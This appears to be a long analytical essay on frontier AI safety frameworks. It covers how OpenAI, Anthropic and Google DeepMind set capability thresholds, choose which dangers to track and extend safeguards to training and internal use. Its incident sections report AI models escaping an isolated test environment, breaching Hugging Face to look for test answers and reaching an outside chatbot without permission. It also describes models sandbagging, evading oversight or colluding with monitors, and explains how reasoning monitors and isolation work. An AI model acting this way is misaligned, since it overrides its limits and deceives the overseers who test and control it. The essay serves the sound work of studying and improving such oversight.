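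This approach makes good use of imperfect tests. A false alarm takes some staff time, so Google can set the alert score low, and a test can be useful without proving anything about real harm. But someone still has to decide how far below the critical level to set the alert, which takes the same kind of forecast that Anthropic could not make for its sixfold margin. The alert is also informative only the first time. When every new model triggers it, staff have to rely on trials, expert opinion and argument to decide whether a model has crossed the critical level. They are then in Anthropic's zone of ambiguity, although they should have had more time to prepare.

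### Whether an argument is easier to bend

In 2024, when Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, critics raised the main objection to relying on arguments instead of fixed tests. In an online discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, one participant complained that employees would now design tests as they went along and that the decision would rest with a chief executive who had a huge incentive to release models. A company that has named its test and passing score must either accept the result or visibly change the rule, whereas one that relies on an argument can give slightly more weight to the reassuring evidence each time without anyone outside seeing that the standard has changed.

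Another participant replied that the critics were remembering a rule that had never existed, because the 2023 policy had not specified any evaluation in full detail or required Anthropic to design its tests before training a model. The participant added that under the new policy, the chief executive could only approve or reject a written case that a model was below the threshold. The reply fairly corrects the critics about the old tests, but it does less to answer their worry about incentives, because a chief executive who can approve a weak case has most of the power they feared.

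Mowshowitz made a broader objection after the August report. If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, he expects the developer to change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. He thinks companies should usually honor the threshold even then, and accept some real drawbacks, because people in a hurry to release a model are good at finding reasons a rule should not apply. He would still allow rules to become more lenient, since developers would otherwise avoid writing strict ones, but he wants much stronger evidence before a change, above all when a model is about to cross a threshold.

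Anthropic's record on automated research partly fits this prediction. The company revised the definition twice in the months before it declared the threshold met, and the July revision added a comparison with the fastest earlier progress. But Anthropic still made that declaration, and based it on a forecast when it could have waited for firmer data. A company determined to avoid the threshold would probably not have done that, although a warning to investors also protects the company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz himself credits Anthropic with voluntarily disclosing a lot of alarming information in August, and expects developers to act on an obvious danger even if no model has technically crossed a threshold.

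The best reply to the critics is that testers can skew a fixed test too. They can choose easy questions, make little effort to elicit a model's abilities, or keep using an exam that is no longer informative. A saturated test is also a poor basis for a commitment. If Anthropic had promised in 2023 to apply its strongest safeguards to any model that passed a certain biology quiz, by now it would either be applying them to nearly every model it makes or have changed the quiz.

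A developer that relies on a written argument could keep much of the discipline of a threshold by stating, before each test, which result would change its mind. Anthropic did not do this in its biological assessment of Mythos 5.2. In one exercise, teams of experts used the model on a difficult research problem. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model was below its threshold for new biological weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the conclusion but called such decisions "a function of vibes," and asked what number would have triggered the threshold. If Anthropic had specified a number beforehand, such as a feasibility score of 6 or 30 days of saved work, it could still have argued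 later that the number was wrong, but it would have had to do so in public, about a result that readers could see.

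## Which dangers a framework tracks

In December 2023 OpenAI's safety framework covered four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and models that act on their own. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion and moved nuclear weapons to a lower-tier list because neither met its written conditions for what belongs in the framework. It did not claim that models were bad at persuading people or that nuclear weapons had become less dangerous.

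Such decisions come before any problem with tests, because a company will rarely test for a danger that nobody has listed.

### Five conditions for a place on the list

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses most closely on "tracked" dangers, which OpenAI tests for before each major release and prepares safeguards against in advance. To be tracked, a danger must meet five conditions, which draw partly on an earlier framework by Meta.

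| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal path from the model's ability to severe harm |
| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm |
| Severe | Thousands of people could die or suffer grave injury, or the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Net new | Without advanced AI, the same attackers could not cause this harm at the same scale or cost |
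| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could remedy it |

Suppose Tarn's chatbot repeats a false story about a vaccine to millions of users, and over ten years 5,000 people die of a disease the vaccine could have prevented. This danger is plausible, severe and arguably new, since nobody in 2021 could hold millions of private conversations so cheaply. But Tarn cannot measure it in the weeks before a release, because no quick test can predict vaccination rates ten years later. The harm is also slow, and health officials could campaign against the story. Tarn would therefore leave the danger off the list.

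It makes sense to require measurability, because a capability threshold that nobody can test for may never trigger anything and can give the impression that someone is monitoring the danger. But whether a company can measure a danger depends on the company as well as the danger. OpenAI gave two kinds of reason for moving nuclear weapons. The first was that builders need fissile material and specialized equipment, which suggests that a chatbot would add little risk. The second was that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, which is a reason to think OpenAI cannot tell whether the risk is large or small.

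If applied strictly, the measurability condition could remove a danger from a framework just as it becomes serious. Anthropic's quick biology tests stopped being informative because its models passed most of them, and a company in that position loses its measurements when it most needs them. OpenAI's wording would still let it track such a danger if it *can* construct a test, but harder tests cost more and take longer.

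### Persuasion leaves one framework and enters another

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated persuasion by how much human skill a model could reproduce at almost no cost. A "Low" model was about as persuasive as a poor article. A "Medium" model was about as persuasive as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. A "High" model had the influence of a "country-wide change agent," presumably someone like a national political leader. A "Critical" model could get almost anyone to act against their own natural interest. OpenAI would release only models that rated Medium or lower once safeguards were in place, so persuasiveness alone could in principle have blocked a release.

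The 2025 framework removed that possibility. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit its criteria, without specifying which one it failed, and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It would rely on its published rules for model behavior, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, wrote in their headline that the company no longer saw mass manipulation as a critical risk, which is a slightly stronger claim than OpenAI made. Still, the replacement measures mostly deal with how people use a model, and none of them would hold back a release because the model was too persuasive.

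In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz wrote that he could find only one technical explanation for excluding persuasion, the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. Severity seems a weaker explanation. A manipulated election has no obvious death toll, but OpenAI included persuasion in 2023 under nearly the same definition of catastrophe. Mowshowitz also objected that the purpose of preparing is to track a danger long before it becomes a problem. In the same revision, OpenAI created a second list for "research categories" that do not meet the five conditions but could still contribute to severe harm. His objection is stronger because OpenAI put nuclear weapons on that list but left persuasion off.

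Five months after OpenAI removed this danger from its framework, Google DeepMind added it to its own. Flynn and colleagues announced a critical level for models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, where severe harm could reasonably result. The new level built on the company's earlier research into how AI systems manipulate people.

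Google seems to agree with OpenAI that manipulation does its damage slowly. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) argues that the slower harm, and society's ability to defend itself, count against very costly protection of the model's weights. Google used this belief to decide how much security such a model needs, while OpenAI, if Mowshowitz is right, used much the same belief to decide whether to track the danger at all. If the belief is wrong, the mistake would do less harm under Google's approach, because its staff should still notice when a model becomes unusually manipulative. Google still calls the level exploratory and expects that it may change substantially.

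In May 2026 OpenAI listed persuasion again, now as "harmful manipulation," among four dangers in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet its legal duties. That document sets a much lower bar for severe harm, including incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of OpenAI's approach to the most serious risks, according to the announcement. In the new framework, OpenAI divides each of the other three dangers into three tiers of capability and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, but it does neither for manipulation. It describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and still thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it, the belief that had led it to stop listing persuasion earlier.

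### What the experiments mean for that decision

Researchers have learned a lot about AI persuasion since April 2025. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI with laypeople, elite competitive debaters and 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations each. In written discussions, the canvassers shifted people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points on average. AI's effect was 5.9 points larger (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5), or nearly twice the canvassers' effect. A further study compared how well AI and the canvassers persuaded participants to give real money to charity.

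These results weaken two possible reasons for dropping the category. They show that researchers can measure persuasive ability through people's donations as well as their stated opinions. They also suggest that AI offers something new, because a campaign could never hire enough professional canvassers to talk to everyone. However, the canvassers may have been at a disadvantage in writing if they usually work by voice or in person. Persuading someone to donate to charity is also very different from causing the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's definition. The measurability condition requires tests that track severe harm, and an experiment on attitudes does this only if someone can explain how changed attitudes would lead to such harm.

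A company would also need a test that distinguishes one model from another. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two survey experiments with 19,145 participants and seven models from four developers. The models outperformed ordinary campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. Earlier research had found that language models were no more persuasive than standard campaign methods, so OpenAI's decision was easier to defend when the company made it than it is now.

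One argument about reach still supports OpenAI. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Experiments that recruit people to talk to a chatbot mostly measure the second step. Outside an experiment, a campaign would have to get millions of voters to start the conversation, which could be harder. A pre-release test would therefore measure only part of the danger, so a developer would also have to track how many people the model reaches.

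A chatbot that millions of people already use for other things would not need to attract an audience, so even a small effect on their opinions could matter. If it quietly moved opinion by 1 percentage point and the shift carried over fully into votes, a candidate with 50.5% in a two-candidate race would fall to 49.5% and lose.

Together, the studies make it hard to justify leaving persuasion off the research list, even though they do not show that it meets all five conditions. Listing it would have required OpenAI to develop a threat model and better tests, but not to promise to hold back any release.

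### Models that hide what they can do

In 2023 OpenAI listed its tests for deception under persuasion, along with tests of whether a model could trick people into giving up secrets or access. When OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, it put deception in a new research category called "undermining safeguards." This covers a model that deceives its overseers, colludes with the models that monitor it, or plants weaknesses in the code of its own safeguards. Another new category, "sandbagging," covers a model that performs differently in a safety test than it would in real use.

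These additions changed an assumption behind every test result. A tester who takes a low score at face value assumes that the model was trying. Under the new framework, OpenAI should respond to sandbagging by finding a way to draw out the hidden ability or using a cautious upper estimate of it. Suppose Tarn treats a score of 60 on its biology exam as dangerous, and its new model scores 45. On other tasks, the testers find that the model scores up to 20 points lower when it can tell it is being tested. The cautious estimate is then 65, so Tarn should treat the model as dangerous.

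OpenAI had, at least on paper, discarded the assumption that a low score always means low ability. But its conditions for tracking a danger kept sandbagging, in which a model hides an ability, off the main list. One condition is that the danger be measurable, and sandbagging is very hard to measure because a model that hides an ability well looks like a model without it. The condition therefore gives a lower status to one of the main threats to measurement. OpenAI partly made up for this by attaching duties to its tracked dangers. For example, if a model reaches a high level in any of them, the case for its safeguards must hold up against whatever ability to undermine safeguards the testers have found.

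How much this requires is uncertain. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary by an outside reader, called some of the proposed safeguards against misaligned models "quite worrying" and said it was very unclear how much assurance would be enough. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) make a broader argument, stated in their title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They distinguish between what a policy demands, encourages and merely allows. Much of what OpenAI promises for its research categories is more research.

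The same revision, in 2025, downgraded self-replication to a research category because OpenAI's threat models for it were not yet mature. In 2023, a model that could survive and copy itself with little human help would have reached the Critical level of a tracked category. Anthropic had made a similar change six months before OpenAI, when it turned its threshold for this ability into a checkpoint. In August 2026, OpenAI announced changes to its safety practices after an unreleased model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The incident should help OpenAI describe in more detail how a model might escape control, though it doesn't show that a model can survive on its own.

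### Google's lower tier

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework changed how it groups and grades dangers. A *tracked capability level* marks an ability that could lead to significant but not severe harm. This is the lower of Google's two tiers, whereas OpenAI uses "tracked" for its upper list. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, both levels concern attackers with low to medium resources, but they differ in the scale of the harm. Google gives no numbers for that scale, but a chemical attack on one building might belong to the lower level and an attack on a city to the upper one.

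The lower level also requires less. Google must assess the remaining risk at both levels before an external release, but only critical levels have alert thresholds and require a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. For some dangers only, the new tier ended Google's assumption that its framework could focus on the most extreme outcomes and leave smaller ones to its ordinary safety practices. Manipulation has no tracked level, so a model as persuasive as those in the recent experiments, but not capable of severe harm, would not reach any threshold in the framework.

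The second tracked level covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when it understands its own circumstances and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control. Google must then assess the risk periodically, including the risk from high-risk uses inside the company. If the risk is unacceptable, Google must add measures such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. Google may also accept the risk if the model is very unlikely to be inclined to undermine that control.

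Google placed this level in the domain that combines misalignment with automated AI research. The merger looks mostly like a change of label, because the combined domain still has separate levels for stealth and research ability. A model that is good at evading oversight but poor at research would still reach the stealth level. The more important change is that Google now has a regular procedure for misalignment, which it had treated as an exploratory topic. But it put misalignment on the lower tier of that procedure, whereas an earlier version of the framework had used critical levels for deceptive reasoning. Google evidently takes the danger more seriously in practice, while asking for less proof of safety than it does at a critical level.

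### Anthropic's scarce specialist

In May 2026, Anthropic kept new chemical and biological weapons as a category in its policy but changed the threat model behind it, rewriting the threshold in version 3.3.

| | Version 3.1 (April 2026) | Version 3.3 (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Significantly helps attackers | Takes the place of scarce human experts |
| Typical attacker | A moderately resourced team with expert support | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
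| Work covered | Making or obtaining a weapon and using it | The whole process from design to use, which would otherwise need a world-leading specialist |
| Possible damage | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The new threshold requires a model to replace a specialist rather than only speed up an expert team, but it also covers less destructive weapons. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a critical review, is therefore not quite right to call it strictly harder to cross. A model that halves the time an expert team needs to develop something far worse than COVID-19, but cannot replace anyone on the team, crosses only the old threshold. A model that can replace the specialist, but only for a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19, crosses only the new one. The first model will probably come earlier, since helping an expert is easier than replacing one, so the review is probably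 right that the revision lets models become more capable before they cross.

According to the policy's changelog, version 3.3 "revises" the threshold. Anthropic instead called the change a clarification in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the safety report released with the model. It argued that its earlier reasons for thinking a model was below the old threshold would also show that the model was below the new one. But that would also be true if the new threshold were simply higher, because any model below the old threshold would also be below a higher one. To show that the two thresholds meant the same thing, Anthropic would also have to show that any model below the new one would have been below the old one.

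The system card gives reason to doubt this. In it, Anthropic acknowledged that it was uncertain how much the model might speed up weapons development by attackers who already had expertise. That uncertainty bore directly on whether the model had crossed the threshold under the old wording, which used an expert-backed team as an example, but it matters much less under the new wording.

Anthropic also ran only automated biology tests on Opus 4.8, without expert testers or trials with human participants, because the model was less capable overall than the earlier Mythos Preview. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, another critique, noted that Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview on two of the tests, and questioned whether Anthropic should have skipped new evaluations just after rewriting the threshold.

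The new wording does make it easier for testers to decide what to measure, because it describes a particular kind of specialist. "Significantly help" is vague, and a model that saves an expert a few weeks of library research might already qualify. One of the automated tests compared models with 57 skilled people on an RNA sequence design task. Opus 4.8 beat at least 90% of them at predicting how sequences would behave, but did not reach the top quarter at designing new ones. Results like these are some evidence of whether a model could replace an expert, although the people in the test were not the few hundred specialists described in the threshold.

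Anthropic's threshold now depends on the assumption that scarce expertise is the main barrier to a new weapon. If the main barrier were instead the months of trial and error that a competent team needs, a model could remove it without replacing any world-leading specialist, and therefore without crossing the threshold. Anthropic narrowed its threat model to one obstacle and published no evidence in the changelog that this obstacle matters most.

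In the same version, Anthropic renamed the danger "High-stakes sabotage opportunities" to "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" but left its description unchanged. The changelog lists "minor terminology changes," which describes this edit fairly.

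## From guarding releases to guarding training and internal use

A developer that has listed the right dangers must also decide when to start guarding against them. In the early safety frameworks, developers mostly assumed that serious danger begins when the public gets the model, so they applied their safeguards at release.

Guarding releases made sense for a chatbot. Suppose Tarn has 500 employees and 10 million customers, and one person in a million would use its model to build a weapon. Tarn should expect about ten such people among its customers and almost certainly none on its staff. A filter that starts on release day would cover nearly all of that risk.

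The estimate fails when a model can do damage without a malicious user. If Tarn runs 10,000 copies of an agent overnight and each copy takes 1,000 actions, the model has taken 10 million actions before any customer sees it. The danger now depends on how much the model does and how much it can access. Both may be greatest during training and testing, before Tarn has finished making the model safe.

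### Early rules and their exceptions

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) proposed safety standards that centered on deployment. Developers would assess a model's risks, let outsiders examine its behavior, use the results to decide whether to deploy it, and monitor it after deployment. Most of these steps would not apply to a model the developer never planned to deploy.

OpenAI's 2025 framework followed the same order, except that it also required safeguards for Critical models during development, "irrespective of deployment plans." OpenAI therefore accepted that a model could be dangerous inside the company, but only once it was extremely capable.

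Others had made exceptions earlier. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* advised companies to be ready to pause development as well as deployment if they lacked the right protections. In its statement for the 2023 UK AI safety summit, OpenAI mentioned protecting the weights of unreleased models, which a thief could misuse as easily as released ones. Anthropic promised in its first policy to pause training, and METR lists testing during training among the common elements of safety frameworks. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which borrowed from aviation and nuclear power, recommended managing risks before the final training run, partly because it would be less of a burden then.

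These exceptions mainly covered theft and models above a very high threshold. They did much less to address the harm a research model below that threshold might do while its developer was testing it.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models escaped their isolated test environment, compromised some of OpenAI's research systems and broke into Hugging Face, where they looked for the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release (OpenAI, 2026), so a rule that took effect at release would not have applied to it.

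OpenAI had deliberately left its customer safeguards off during the test. This had some justification, because a test with the safeguards on would partly measure the safeguards. To find out how much dangerous biology its chatbot can provide, Tarn has to test it with the filter off. But the developer then needs another form of protection, and OpenAI was relying mostly on isolation.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledged that the company had not extended its release safeguards to all internal evaluations. The monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble covered many of the company's most advanced training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not these evaluations.

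OpenAI has given two explanations for leaving the tests unmonitored. It said it had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, which was internal deployment and advanced training. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also said that the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to Constantin. Together, these explanations suggest that OpenAI assumed testing a model was less dangerous than using it, and that this particular model could not do much damage.

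OpenAI later estimated that its models could become more than 100 times less likely to attack surrounding systems when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. It also estimated that its newer monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face. The second estimate may be too optimistic, since OpenAI had used what it learned from the breach to improve its monitoring. But if the estimates are even roughly right, the company already had much of the protection it needed but had reserved it for other uses.

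OpenAI also had warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent communicating with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team fixed the problems it knew about, but those leading the response did not understand the significance of what colleagues had seen in May, and the tests resumed.

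Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on July 16, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own models. By then about eight weeks had passed since the first sign. On the day it made the connection, OpenAI also published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), about a model trained to work on tasks for a long time. Limited internal use had revealed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI had paused access to the model. OpenAI therefore already had separate evidence that serious problems could first appear before release.

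### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

On August 7 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face breach. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attacks on such targets when given only a general goal.

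The evidence was only a few days old, and OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, including during training and testing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the existing framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over its cyber abilities.

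OpenAI applied an exception for Critical models that was already in its framework, so it did not have to change its mind to do this. It also acted while still uncertain, much as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4.

By September 1, OpenAI had reached a firmer assessment and designated Astra as Critical, its first model to reach that level. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those problems during training, so it built another test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate expert-led exercises, it found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

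Developers can get much more direct evidence about a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks than about its ability to help make biological weapons. Testers can let a model attack a copy of a real browser and see whether the attack works. For biological weapons, they have to guess how a written answer would translate into laboratory success.

In the same announcement, OpenAI wrote that Astra could contribute to severe harm if malicious people used it or if the model took harmful actions that nobody had authorized. It said unauthorized actions were a risk during internal development as well as after release, openly dropping the assumption that a model this capable becomes dangerous only once the public can use it.

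### Slower training and wider monitoring

Right after the breach, OpenAI stopped running its advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed the suspended projects one by one to decide which could resume. For two weeks, it also halted reinforcement learning (training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success) on the newest models it meant to deploy. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced this on August 18 and added that the largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on August 28, after introducing new security requirements.

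Developers disagree about whether anyone should promise such pauses in advance, but the changes to monitoring may last longer than the pause did.

| Work inside OpenAI | Monitoring before the breach | Requirement announced on August 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Many advanced runs | All runs that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Evaluations | Not the ones involved in the breach | All evaluations that use tools, for the same models |
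| Other work in which Astra uses tools | No blanket requirement | All of it, since August 7 |

OpenAI estimated that monitoring requires additional computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use, though this varies a lot between projects. If Tarn used 1,000 chips to run its models during tests, it would need about 200 more for the monitors. The monitors would then use a sixth of the combined 1,200 chips, and a smaller share of all the chips Tarn owned, rather than "a fifth of the machine," as Constantin put it.

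Even so, those 200 chips are a lot to set aside for monitoring that usually produces no visible result. A research team that wants them can show what it would do with them, while the monitoring team may have only a list of false alarms to show. The pharmaceutical companies that became less careful some years after a serious error probably faced similar trade-offs.

OpenAI also changed how staff should respond to alerts. In June, staff reviewed a suspicious case and saw no need to stop the test. Under the new rule for the most serious alerts, they should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Uncertainty is now a reason to stop, whereas TEPCO had treated it as a reason to keep its old tsunami estimate.

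The rule was soon tested when, on September 20, an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot it should not have been able to reach. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese account of OpenAI's safeguards, reports that the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later. Staff stopped the work about two and a half hours after that. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated.

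This was a great improvement on eight weeks. But if the alert was of the most serious kind, OpenAI missed its 30-minute target by a wide margin. In November it introduced a central control system that can stop research models from producing output within 35 seconds of a command. That will help much more if the September delay came from shutting down the work than if people spent most of the time deciding whether to give the command.

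The September case also shows the limits of testing for the previous accident. In August, OpenAI built a test modeled on the Hugging Face breach. Without its customer safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of the trials, while Astra never did. Within three weeks of publishing the result, OpenAI had found another agent operating outside its limits, though that agent may have been running on a different model.

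### Three stages and an unfinished framework

On September 28, during this second pause, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case like those used in aviation, but OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats that standard as a distant goal.

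OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes the company's safeguards from training to release. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI divides a model's life into three stages, and a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, on isolated systems | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees doing their ordinary work | Alignment (training the model to behave as intended), filters and monitoring |
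| External deployment | The public and other organizations | Alignment, filters and later investigation of misuse |

The research stage now has the tightest isolation because OpenAI does not think it can yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. It also gives other reasons for being strict this early. Research models have not finished the safety training and review required for release. Researchers sometimes run them at a scale customers rarely would, as when OpenAI used 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in the mathematics of fluids. And during training, models take huge numbers of actions that no person checks individually.

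OpenAI describes the move to internal deployment as a major change in risk. The model can then reach the internet, the company's source code and its employees' Slack messages, so a mistake could directly affect the systems OpenAI builds everything else on. Before this step, staff test the model's alignment and how easy it is to monitor. They also install the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that the customer version would have. Under the old assumption, many of these measures could have waited until release.

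OpenAI promised in August to "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to bring the new safeguards together. Axios described this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from 2023. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new practices in late September, and the rewrite had apparently not appeared by early December. The posts from October 7 to November 9 on OpenAI's *Safety* news page include no new version, and the November document explains current practice without replacing the framework. OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework before the breach, so it is not the rewrite.

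OpenAI's written general rule for High models still starts at deployment, so its practice is stricter than its policy. There is a decent argument for waiting to update the policy, since the company changed its internal controls several times between July and November, and a framework finished in August would have missed what it learned in September. Meanwhile, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October, used the breach to argue for stronger standards across the industry.

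The delay creates a risk, though. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework, but a practice described only in a blog post has no equivalent protection. A manager who wanted to save computing power could propose cutting monitoring without proposing to amend the framework. And a new employee who looked up the official policy would find the rule that did not cover the research prototype.

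### Anthropic's contractors

OpenAI's old assumption was at least visible in its written rules. Anthropic found one that nobody had written down.

AI developers pay contractors to talk to their models and judge the answers, and then use those judgments in training. In May 2025 Anthropic began deploying models with filters that block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms contractors used. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced 133 million exchanges, an average of about 2,700 each. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations as well as rate prepared answers.

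Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less capable kind of weapon-maker described in Anthropic's policy. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the filters, along with the records that would have alerted reviewers to suspicious conversations. Reviewers would therefore have received no alerts, whether or not the contractors behaved well.

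Anthropic seems to have thought of the platforms as part of building a model, although their users were much more like the public. If one person in a million were malicious (an invented rate), the chance of at least one among 50,000 contractors would be about 5%. Among Tarn's 500 employees, it would be 0.05%.

Anthropic published its first risk report in February 2026, while the filters were still off. It later wrote that this report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface." The question of whether the contractors were safe had never come up, so nobody had argued that they were. In its August report, Anthropic corrected its February estimate of the risk from its models, raising it from very low to low.

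In the August report, Anthropic separately raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) links this change to incidents in which Anthropic's models carried out cyberattacks during tests. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported a rating of very low, but it raised the rating because it was less certain. In the contractor case, by contrast, it had found a specific hole in its protections.

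To look for harm, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written in the affected period. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from red-teaming, in which people ask dangerous questions to test a model. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations. They found a handful that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

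I find this fairly reassuring, since making a weapon would probably take long and repeated help. But reading flagged conversations can't show how many harmful ones Sonnet 5 missed, and the random sample was small. If 5% of the red-teaming conversations had been concerning, a sample of 30 would have included none about a fifth of the time (0.95^30). Real misuse would also be hardest to recognize in red-teaming, where dangerous questions are normal.

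Anthropic, however, wrote that the discovery suggested "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us." It had some reason to think so, because in April 2026 an outside tip had led it to discover that a few contractors had gained unauthorized access to its models. For about two weeks, their access included Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, again without the biological filters. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and found that nobody had taken model weights or customer data.

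The company said it disclosed these failures partly so that other developers would look for the same gaps. When The Next Web covered the report in August, no competitor had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

### An incident, a forecast and a discovery

The old assumption failed in three different ways within a year, so the cases can be compared by the stages of unlearning described earlier.

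| Stage | Hugging Face breach | Forecast about Astra | Contractor platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the failure | Signs from late May, which OpenAI understood in July | Tests in early August | After as much as 11 months |
| Doubting the belief | OpenAI admitted underestimating the model | Unnecessary, since the framework already covered the case | Anthropic admitted that it had overlooked the platforms |
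| Suspending the routine | Two-week halt in training, and a longer one for the largest run | Pause in Astra work that fell short on security | The unfiltered access ended in April |
| Replacing it | Wider monitoring, stronger isolation and safety reviews between stages | Stronger safeguards during development | A corrected rating that counts the platforms as a risk |
| Preventing its return | No revised framework yet | An existing written rule | No new check reported |

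The companies reacted fastest where someone had written down beforehand what would count as a warning. The Critical threshold had a definition, tests and a required response, and OpenAI acted within a day of deciding that Astra might have reached it. People saw the signs in May, but OpenAI's rules on escalating such concerns were too unclear to get the information to the right people. The contractor platforms had no warning sign to watch for, and apparently nobody was monitoring them.

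The comparison is a little unfair to the people who missed the signs in May. OpenAI assessed Astra less than three weeks after disclosing the breach, when its staff must have been unusually alert. They might have taken the same test results less seriously in the spring. OpenAI told reporters that its new measures were not only a reaction to Hugging Face, and the dates partly support this. The first restrictions on research systems came right after the breach, while the rule to monitor all of Astra's work with tools followed the forecast.

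Doubt is the least documented stage. Both companies have described what they concluded, but outsiders do not know whether anyone at OpenAI had argued before July for monitoring evaluations, or who decided against it. The Next Web describes what Anthropic's review found but not what led staff to look. These details would help other companies more than another statement of the lesson. If an employee had raised the problem and lost the argument, the remedy would be to give dissenters more influence. If nobody had thought of it, the company would need a better way to search for unwritten assumptions.

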